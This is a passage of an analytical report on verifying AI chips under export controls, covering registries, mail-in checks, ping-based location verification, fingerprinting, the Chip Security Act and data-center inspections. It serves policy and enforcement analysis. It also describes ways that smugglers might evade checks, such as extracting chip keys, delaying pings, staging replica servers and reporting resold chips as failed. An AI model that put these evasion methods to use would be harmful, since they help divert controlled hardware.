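For example, if 10,000 out of a million registered chips are missing, each random pick has a 99 per cent chance of hitting a chip that is still in place. The chance that 229 picks all do so is about 10 per cent, so 229 inspections give 90 per cent confidence of finding at least one missing chip. Repeating them every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. If 10,000 were missing from ten million registered chips, it would take about 4,600 a year. For comparison, BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks on all kinds of goods in 2021.

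Under CNAS's cheapest form of inspection, BIS would require the owner, at short notice, to mail the chip to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world. Staff there would scan the chip's identity, check it for tampering and return it within a day or two. CNAS estimated that the whole programme would cost about $11 million a year for 500 inspections and only about $12 million for 5,000, because most of the money would go on staff.

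This method also works on chips in storage, so the buyer in the server case could not have used its warehouse as an excuse. At CNAS's sampling rate of one chip in 2,000 each year, an owner missing 10,000 chips would expect about five requests a year for those chips, and the chance of receiving none would be below 1 per cent. The weak point is the deadline, which CNAS assumed was too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China without great difficulty or a high risk of detection. A smuggler might well manage it for five chips a year. It would be much harder for a buyer already under suspicion to produce 50 chips at once, and CNAS did suggest directing more inspections at risky buyers.

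### Resale without a record

A registry is useful only if it keeps up with resales. One that records only the first sale would add little to the exporter's own sales ledger. But an owner who sells to a smuggler has a strong reason not to report it. If 5 per cent of chips changed hands each year without a record, nearly a fifth of the entries would name the wrong owner after four years. Inspectors would also waste visits on honest companies that had merely been slow with their paperwork.

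The CNAS design would require owners to report when they resell, lose or destroy a chip. Sellers have a reason to report a resale, because they stay responsible for the chip until the buyer countersigns the transfer. If a reseller with 1,000 registered chips sells 200 of them without reporting it, each request to produce a randomly chosen chip has a one in five chance of landing on a missing one. After ten requests, the reseller's chance of having avoided detection is about 11 per cent. Once a chip is found missing, the reseller has to explain where it is, whether it was dishonest or just careless.

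If the owner fails to produce a chip, CNAS would let BIS investigate that owner and any previous owners, inspect the current owner's premises and temporarily bar it from buying more chips. Including previous owners matters because a shell company has little to lose, while its supplier usually has an established business and needs further deliveries. Under current law, however, the supplier is liable only if it had knowledge of the diversion. A registry would work better if the law also required sellers to confirm that their buyers keep the records up to date, or at least treated a buyer's missing chips as a red flag for its next order.

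Owners could also hide resales by reporting the chips as broken. CNAS estimated that about 5 per cent of A100s, an older Nvidia data-center chip, would fail each year in intensive use. An owner of 10,000 chips could report 500 failures a year without attracting attention, and some of those chips could be working in China. The registry could require owners to hand in failed chips before it closes the chips' entries. This would add little burden if owners are already returning them to the maker for replacement, but chips reported as stolen or burnt would remain a problem.

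The duty would also have to apply abroad, where most of the doubtful resales take place. BIS can fine a foreign reseller for failing to record a sale, but it may not learn of the sale without access to the reseller's books. The proof of possession helps because it doesn't depend on those books. BIS can use a missed reply to identify which reseller to ask about, even if the reseller's government refuses to share records. Chips sold before the registry began would still be missing from it unless their owners registered them.

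### A check at the factory

A registry can also miss new chips if a restricted company designs its own and has them made through a front company. No trusted maker would issue a device certificate for such a chip, so the registry would have no key to record. The US foundry due-diligence rule addresses this gap by presuming, as described earlier, that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip.

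Without the presumption, a chip designer, such as a front company, could have avoided the controls by saying that its chip was not meant for data centers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that when the rule was new, the licence requirement left out some chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers.

The rule depends heavily on who the designer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examines "approved" designers individually. "Authorised" designers have a provisional status, which brings extra due diligence and quarterly reports. After a cut-off date, a designer keeps this status for only 180 days after it applies for full approval. The cut-off was originally April 13, 2026, but BIS (2026) moved it to the end of that year.

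For other designers, the fabricator or packaging company can attest to the chip's transistor count. This attestation is stronger than most evidence in a resale, because the company can examine the chip itself. But it is made once, before the first export, so it can't show what later owners do.

According to Morrison Foerster, which options the November 2026 rule removed for designers without either status depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, describes the change as a sharp cut to a fast track that approved packaging companies had used for designers in third countries. The cut was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in those countries. The report also describes effects on Samsung's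 foundry business and on Korean packaging companies.

The change brings back the ownership problem at the start of the supply chain. A factory applying the rule must find out who ultimately controls a designer, and a well-constructed front can hide that from a factory as well as from a distributor. But BIS can supervise advanced chip factories more closely than resellers because there are far fewer of them, and a shell company would find it hard to fake the years of work and large engineering staff needed to design an advanced chip. The rule can't stop Chinese factories from making chips to Chinese designs, and those chips would not appear in an American registry either.

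## Verifying where a chip is

A chip registry can list a permitted location for each chip, but someone has to check that the chip is there. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. An exporter's records of such a deal would show a sale to India.

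In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. The delay shows the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early study of the method by the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), suggests that regulators could use the results to focus their investigations and to find stolen or missing chips.

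### How a ping limits the distance

The method relies on "landmarks", which are servers at known addresses that the regulator trusts. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
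4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance and passes the result to a reporting server, which compares it with the chip's permitted location.

Let d be the distance between the landmark and the chip, v the speed of the signal and T the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. The signal has to cover at least d in each direction, so the travel alone takes at least 2d/v. Signing the number and passing through the network can only add to that. T is therefore at least 2d/v, which means that:

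d ≤ v × T / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a request to the chip and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away. Most internet traffic goes through fibre, so this is usually the more realistic limit. But a determined smuggler could build a chain of microwave links, which carry signals through the air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. No signal travels faster than that, so the chip must still be within 1,500 km.

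Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 ms. Even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. By the same calculation, a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in under 1 ms to rule out China, because the city is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. With several landmarks, each reply puts the chip inside a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

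Real networks are slower than the formula assumes, because routers add delay and cables rarely run straight. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes a start-up's demonstration in which an H100 exchanged pings with Google data centers around the world. The reply times located the chip to within 500 km, which is precise enough for a chip in Singapore but not for one in Hanoi. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be close and the connection very direct. Even then, pings could not reliably distinguish neighbouring data centers. Export controls seldom need that much precision,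 but a treaty that ties each chip to a particular building would.

### Why a slow reply proves little

The owner of a chip can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, provided the chip's key is still inside it. A slow reply may come from a distant chip, or from a nearby one on a congested network.

In a case like the Russian one, a landmark in Delhi might check chips that the buyer has declared there. Moscow is about 4,300 km away, so a reply from Moscow would take at least 29 ms. A reply in 5 ms would show that the chip was not in Russia, but a reply in 40 ms would not prove that it had left Delhi. A landmark in Moscow could prove that the chip was in Russia by getting a fast reply, but the smuggler could prevent this by delaying every reply by 100 ms or by not replying at all.

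Pings let an honest owner prove compliance, but they can't prove diversion by an uncooperative one. A workable rule has to require a fast reply by a deadline and treat failure as a reason to investigate. The deadline would have to allow for chips in transit or in storage.

Someone also has to notice the failure and know where the chip was supposed to be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making a single body responsible for this, even if the chip changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Enforcement would then not depend on resellers reporting their own missing chips. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer running them would have such a conflict because it would be policing its own customers.

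### Other ways to locate a chip

CSET compares methods of location verification on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, a good method gives results that a regulator can confirm without trusting the chip's owner, locates the chip precisely enough, resists deliberate deception, and is practical to use repeatedly. The table applies these criteria to seven methods. Its entries follow from how the methods work and are not CSET's scores.

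| Method | Verifiability | Accuracy | Security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | High: the landmark takes the measurement | About 30 km at best | Fails if someone extracts the key | Automatic while the chip is online |
| Satellite positioning | Low: the regulator must trust the receiver's report | Metres outdoors, poor inside buildings | A transmitter can imitate the satellites | Automatic where there is a signal |
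| Inventory software | Low: the owner runs it | Down to the rack, if the data are true | The owner can falsify entries | Automatic |
| Video inspection | Medium: the auditor sees only what the camera shows | Does not by itself establish the address | The owner can stage or fabricate the footage | Needs an auditor's time |
| Mail-in check | High: officials examine the chip | Shows only that the chip could arrive by the deadline | Hard to fake the chip, but it may come from elsewhere | Suits small samples |
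| Hidden shipment tracker | High: investigators read the signal themselves | Good while the tracker gets a signal | The buyer can find and remove it | Ends when the tracker does |
| Physical visit | High: the inspector is in the room | Exact | The owner can stage replicas unless the inspector tests the machines | Slow and costly |

CSET finds pings and physical inspections the most feasible ways to verify a chip's location, and considers pings more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory tools, mail-in checks and video. Pings are also more cost-effective than inspections, and increasingly so as the number of chips rises. CSET therefore prefers centralised pinging, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

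Satellite positioning is a poor way to verify a chip's location, mainly because the receiver makes the measurement, whereas with a ping the verifier does. The receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, so an owner who controls the receiver can falsify the reported position. Data-center chips also lack such receivers, and the buildings block most of the signal.

Video has a similar weakness, since the owner controls what is in front of the camera. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could use AI to fake video feeds. They rate video inspections, including live walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera, as moderately effective. The allegations in the Super Micro case suggest that even crude staging can work.

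The two groups differ most on mail-in checks. Avellar and Grunewald give random mail-in requests the same high rating as pings and visits, whereas CSET ranks them below both. CSET's ranking makes sense for routine monitoring, because a server can ping a chip every day, while mailing one in that often would be impractical. But mail-in checks also reach chips in storage, which makes them a useful backup for pings.

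Hidden trackers can follow chips in transit, when the chips are switched off. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had placed trackers in server shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers. That would have left behind a tracker in the original box, but one inside a server might have stayed with it.

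But buyers in China know about the trackers and have shipments searched so that the devices can be removed before the goods travel on, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, cites a 2012 Supreme Court ruling on GPS tracking to argue that the government needs a warrant or the company's consent to track a private company's shipments. Trackers are therefore better suited to investigating a particular suspect than to routinely checking every exported chip.

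### When the key leaves the chip

A ping locates whatever device holds the chip's secret key. If a smuggler extracts the key, another device at the permitted address can reply in the chip's place, which is worse for the enforcer than no reply. Forwarding the ping's random number to the chip abroad would not deceive the enforcer in the same way, because the extra travel time delays the reply.

Current chips offer limited protection against key extraction. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) names two tools that someone holding an Nvidia chip might use to extract its key: a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip's circuits, and a laser scanning microscope.

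Such attacks would be hard to use on a large scale. Each chip has its own key, so hiding 10,000 chips would take 10,000 extractions, and opening a chip to reach its circuits may ruin it. A flaw that let software read the keys would be much more serious, because a smuggler could easily use it on thousands of chips and then have one computer answer location checks for all of them.

### Recognising a chip without its key

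Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical differences that arise during manufacture. The maker would measure these differences before the sale and record them as the chip's fingerprint. During a location check, the landmark would prompt the chip to repeat the measurement, time the reply, and compare the result with the record. The chip would not need a secret key.

The test uses the many parallel processors inside an Nvidia H200. The processors race to read and increase a shared counter, and the values each one reads show when it got its turns. The order of turns differs from chip to chip. A number called a seed determines which threads (streams of instructions) take part and how long they pause, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The landmark uses a new seed each time, just as it sends a new random number with each ping.

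The researchers rented 24 H200s through a cloud provider and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip correctly.

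With so few chips, the perfect score has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent. An error rate of 1.5 per cent across a million chips would mean 15,000 mistakes in each round of checks. Tee and Happel expect to need more measurements per chip to tell larger numbers of chips apart. They have not yet established whether a fingerprint stays the same after the chip has been moved, restarted or run at a different temperature.

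Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a signal spends travelling. A smuggler who could finish the run 1 per cent faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km of fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that a cheat might speed up the calculation, for instance by overclocking the chip, and that the method also fails if someone can simulate the chip quickly enough. They suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that an attacker who had beaten the known ones might still be caught by a new one.

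The maker would also have to record a fingerprint for every future check, because each seed is safe to use only once. At eight runs per seed, recording enough fingerprints for a daily check over five years would take nearly 12 hours per chip. Chips that smugglers already have would have no recorded fingerprints. Fingerprinting is a promising response to key extraction, but for now pings still depend on keys, with physical checks to catch any keys that have been extracted from their chips.

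### Nvidia's move from optional to required tracking

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software, until then optional, for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, and Nvidia says it will continue its own checks at customers' sites.

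That coverage is small compared with the suspected scale of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, far more than the older estimates discussed earlier suggest. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so a smuggler could avoid it by posing as another kind of buyer.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News. The software's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older Hopper chips such as the H100 cannot provide the same signed proof of identity.

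### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location checking by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to the provisions Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at the time.

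Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring reports to BIS. A report would be due when there is evidence of tampering, or when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted and a reasonable time to check or repair it has passed. This wording suits pings, because a missing or slow reply could trigger a report without anyone having to prove where the chip is.

However, the Act does not require pings. Periodic audits also count as a mechanism, so Commerce could meet the requirement with physical checks alone. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and ping-based signals, with pings the toughest. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the December measure as a choice between location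 tracking and inventory monitoring.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives owners time to move incriminating equipment. The allegedly staged warehouse in the Super Micro case supports this concern. Dorsey sees the range of options as a strength because companies could pick the method that suits them, although on Rehman's reading Commerce would make the choice. CSET recommends letting companies choose at first so they can test different approaches, and having BIS decide later whether to mandate one.

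Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two in which it could choose to require them. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, and Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory.

The Act's supporters often have to answer the charge that it would put a kill switch in every chip. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an American non-profit, quotes a clause saying that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. Geofencing restricts a chip outside a permitted area. The quoted words stop Commerce from using this Act to demand such features, but they do not forbid a company from building them or another law from requiring them. The Center for AI Safety calls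 the clause an explicit ban on these features, which goes further than the quoted words.

Nvidia resisted endorsing the bill in 2025. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, it said they contained no kill switches or backdoors and argued against adding any. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that ping-based tracking needs neither, and attributes Nvidia's resistance to fear of losing overseas customers' trust. That fear is reasonable even if the technical objection is weak. A foreign customer may not want its chips to report to the US government, whether or not the government can switch them off.

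In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's November 30 announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for newer chips. But while the company expressly supported legislation on remote access, it offered only to work with Congress against smuggling.

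CSET is more cautious than the bill's supporters. It expects location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but believes the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. China's government objects to the wider package. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its reaction in July, when legislators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

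The three measures gained momentum in December, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal. On December 3, shortly before the hearing began, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, on December 8, and that the House could vote that week.

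The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act is in the House's final version of the annual defence bill and that Congress is on track to pass the bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good bill to attach other measures to. If the committee's one-year deadline survives and the president signs the bill in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms.

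## What data-center inspections can establish

Pings can't locate a chip that is in storage or offline, and a late reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved. Someone usually has to visit the site to settle such cases. Inspectors can count the machines in a room, read their serial numbers and trace the cables between them. They can't see what the machines did last month or what is in another building, so they have to infer much of what an enforcer wants to know.

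### Four kinds of visit

An export-control end-use check concerns a particular shipment. BIS specialists use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick risky shipments, and an export control officer visits the buyer. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the specialists then recommend one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer restricted access or the officer could not find the goods.

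In a routine treaty inspection of a declared site, Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, check that the site's total computing power is within the agreed limit, and examine activity logs and records of large training runs. A challenge inspection would start from a suspicion about a site, declared or not. The chemical weapons treaty has a procedure for short-notice visits of this kind. Continuous monitoring covers the time between visits, using cameras, seals or resident inspectors.

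| Visit | What prompts it | What inspectors observe | What they must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | A shipment that officials consider risky | The machines, their serial numbers and whether they work | Who uses the machines, and whether they will stay there |
| Routine treaty inspection | A schedule or quota of visits to declared sites | Chip count, serial numbers, cabling and logs | Whether the logs are genuine and cover all the work |
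| Challenge inspection | A suspicion about one site | Whether AI chips are there, and the power and cooling equipment | What the owner removed before they arrived |
| Continuous monitoring | An agreement to watch a site permanently | Movements through the gates, broken seals, people at the racks | What the chips are computing |

Cabling shows how many chips can train a model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting bandwidth by allowing fast links only within groups of, say, 128 chips. Inspectors and cameras could confirm this arrangement without seeing any code, but new training methods may need less bandwidth, which would weaken the limit. Logs can show more about what the chips are computing, but the operator keeps them and may have altered them.

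If a challenge inspection finds an empty hall, the suspicion may have been wrong, or the owner may have cleared the building before inspectors arrived. Heavy power connections and cooling equipment take longer to remove than chips, so they may show that the building once housed a data center, but not which chips it contained.

### Sampling from the register

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data center, but a random sample can show whether many are missing. If a share f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see n chips at random, the probability that they find at least one gap is:

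P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Under the CNAS sampling formula given earlier, for about 95 per cent confidence of finding a gap, inspectors need 59 checks if 5 per cent of the chips are missing, 299 if 1 per cent are, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. Fifty-nine checks are enough to detect that 5 per cent of the chips are missing, whether the site should have 2,000 or 200,000. But 5 per cent of 200,000 is 10,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Inspectors would need 598 checks to have the same chance of detecting that 1,000 chips are missing from 200,000.

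This arithmetic holds only if the inspectors draw the sample from the register and the operator has to produce those particular chips. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a site and the operator has secretly sold 500. If the inspectors choose machines from the racks, or accept the ones the operator shows them, every chip they see will be among the remaining 9,500, so they won't detect the missing chips whether they sample 59 or 5,900. Choosing from the racks can reveal unregistered chips, though, so a thorough inspection would sample from both the register and the racks. The operator should learn the chosen serial numbers only when the inspectors arrive, or it could borrow the missing chips back.

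Data-center chips often sit eight to a server, and smugglers may take whole servers, as they allegedly did in the $2.5 billion case. In that case, an inspector who saves time by reading 59 serial numbers in just eight servers makes only eight independent checks. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, the chance of detecting it falls from 95 per cent to about 34 per cent.

Some chips will be absent for innocent reasons, mainly repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or only about five chips. CNAS had estimated a much higher rate, 5 per cent, for A100s in intensive use. At the lower rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and very few would be away on any given day. Inspectors who found several chips missing from a sample of 59 would have good reason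 for suspicion.

### What BIS can inspect now

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of all the checks, or roughly 1,620. The year before, they had done just over 1,400 in 60 countries, according to a House bill reprinted on congress.wiki.

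These totals cover all kinds of controlled goods, and BIS's annual figures do not show how many checks concerned AI chips. The Office of Inspector General's audit does not show this either, because the office blacked out the types of goods at BIS's request.

The number of officers is also uncertain. The House bill gives 11 as of 2025, and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Either BIS had hired quickly or he was counting other staff too. If 12 officers did the 1,620 checks, each averaged about 135 in a year, or more than one every two working days including travel, which would leave little time to open servers.

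Inspection coverage is thinnest where chip smuggling is a particular concern. One officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Southeast Asia includes four of the five countries that the November export rule added to the licence requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

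BIS also has trouble following up the checks it orders. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for checks after delivery, about one for every 14,600 exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 99 of these cases still open, some after more than four years. In 23 of them, nobody had made the check, and BIS's managers learned this only from the auditors. In 13 others, the results had been unsatisfactory but staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth only $1.75 million, roughly the price of 35 AI chips in servers, so no large chip shipment escaped inspection this way. These lapses would matter much more in a programme that relied on investigating missing chips.

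The enforcement unit's funding is growing, though perhaps not by enough. The unit had $87 million in 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), and $122 million in 2026. The administration asked for $301 million for 2027, which would raise the number of officials overseas from 25 to 65. *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the 40 new posts as positions for export control officers. Kessler said that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

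For random sampling, however, the shortage of officers may be less of an obstacle than BIS's lack of a current list of chips to sample from. BIS could probably manage a worldwide sample of 299 chips. That would take at most 299 visits, about a sixth of the number of checks it made in 2025, and fewer if many of the chips were in the same large data centers.

### Precedents from nuclear and missile treaties

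Proposals for treaty inspections borrow heavily from arms control. IAEA inspectors put seals with unique identifiers on containers of nuclear material, so they can tell on their next visit whether anyone has opened a container. The agency also uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year to count missiles, warheads and bombers. Its predecessor START I also provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities.

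In portal monitoring, inspectors watch the gates that controlled items have to pass through. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of data centers' gates, with fences and cameras to stop anyone from taking chips out another way. In 2024, they thought that this could be ready in less than two years and that inspectors could start counting chips and checking their identities in less than one.

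The analogy with missile inspections is weakest for checking what leaves a site. A missile needs a large vehicle, so guards at a missile plant can ignore anything smaller. Someone could carry several AI chips out of a data center in a rucksack, so guards there would have to search people and parcels as well as lorries. There are also millions of AI chips, whereas New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Missile inspectors could hope to account for every item, while chip inspectors would have to rely on random sampling, which only partly makes up for the larger number.

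Inspectors would also learn less from seals on chips than from seals on uranium. Nobody can enrich uranium while it stays in a sealed container, but a chip in a sealed cabinet keeps computing. Its owner can switch it from weather forecasting to a forbidden training run by loading different software, without touching the seal. Cameras have the same limitation. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands, where a forbidden test would have been visible. Data-center racks look the same whatever they compute, so inspectors would need the separate workload checks discussed later to establish what the chips are running.

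Inspectors can search for missing nuclear material by testing environmental samples for particles of it. Chips leave no such trace, and Scher and Thiergart expect lost ones to be hard to find because they look like other computers from a distance. In other respects chips are easier to control. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and unlike uranium, each chip can have its own identity and respond to queries about it.

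Seals would have to allow for maintenance. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, staff at a site with 10,000 chips would open a server about once every eight days to replace a chip, and an inspector or a camera could watch each time. At the rate CNAS estimated, staff would open more than one server a day. Repairs to fans and network cards would add to either figure.

### Secrets, cost and deception

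Data-center owners may fear that inspectors will learn trade secrets or help someone steal a model. In some futures Scher and Thiergart consider, a government would guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their study to verification methods that could protect models, data and code. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing.

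This objection is stronger against a training cap than against an export control. Inspectors checking that exported chips are still in place need serial numbers and perhaps signed replies from the chips, neither of which reveals a model. They would still see the site's layout, which may be commercially sensitive, and a dishonest inspector could plant a device. An attested inventory, in which every connected chip regularly signs a reply, would reduce both risks because fewer people would have to enter the site. Under a training cap, inspectors may need logs or code, which a list of chips can't replace. No chip feature gives inspectors a right of entry, so a state that refuses access remains a separate problem.

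Inspections also require a lot of skilled labour. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where a less labour-intensive check had found an anomaly. They would also let accredited private auditors do some of the work. Peters notes that BIS's enforcement unit brought in $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures in 2025, about three times its budget. These figures show that enforcement can pay for itself, but about half of the penalties came from a single settlement over chip-design technology, so routine visits to data centers might not.

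*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips store snapshots of the models they train and that inspectors check a sample of those chips. It estimates that enforcing a rule on training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more might require an international inspectorate about as large as the IAEA. The number of chips to inspect is roughly a fixed share of the total stock, which has grown considerably since 2023. Confirming that chips are present is a simpler task, and an attested inventory would reduce the work involved because inspectors could concentrate on the chips that did not respond.

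Staged displays undermine sampling because a replica with the right label can hide a gap from inspectors. If inspectors recognise a replica only half the time, they need 119 checks instead of 59 to detect a 5 per cent gap. If they never recognise one, no number of checks is enough. In response to the alleged deception in the server case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to obtain the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival. They should also examine the labels for signs of tampering. A stronger method is to screen by serial number and then ask for the signed reply described earlier, which a replica can't give.

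The time between visits is harder to cover. If inspectors visited once a year on a random date, they would have about a one in twelve chance of arriving during a month-long training run. Ansari considers physical inspection deployable today but notes that it cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras can fill some of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that any attempt to tamper with one is recorded. They also suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, so that an owner would have to deceive several independent systems at once.

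Tamper-evident casings could show inspectors that someone had opened a server since their last visit. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such casings and seals would take one to five years to develop, and that owners could fit some of them to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing stronger, tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem.

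A casing would also make an attested inventory more trustworthy, because an owner would have to break the casing to extract a key by physical attack. The chips could then report every day, while inspectors came only occasionally to examine a random sample of casings. If an owner had opened 5 per cent of them, checking 59 would again give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened casing. But the casings would stay intact if the owner misused the chips or extracted keys through a software flaw.

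## Identifying the customer behind rented compute

An inspector may find every chip in its rack, working and unopened, while a company that could not lawfully buy those chips rents them from another country. To identify that company, an enforcer depends mainly on the cloud provider, which signs the contract, sends the bills and controls access.

### Customer, user and beneficial owner

The customer is the party that contracts with the provider, and the user is whoever logs in and runs programs. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 per cent of it.

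Suppose a Chinese AI company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which rents 1,000 H100s from a reseller in Malaysia, which in turn rents them from the data center's operator. The operator's customer is the reseller, but the users are engineers in Shanghai, and the subsidiary's beneficial owners are the people who control its Chinese parent. The operator could check the reseller thoroughly, find that a Malaysian businesswoman owns it, and never learn of the Chinese company. A useful check therefore has to establish whether the customer will sublet the chips, and to whom.

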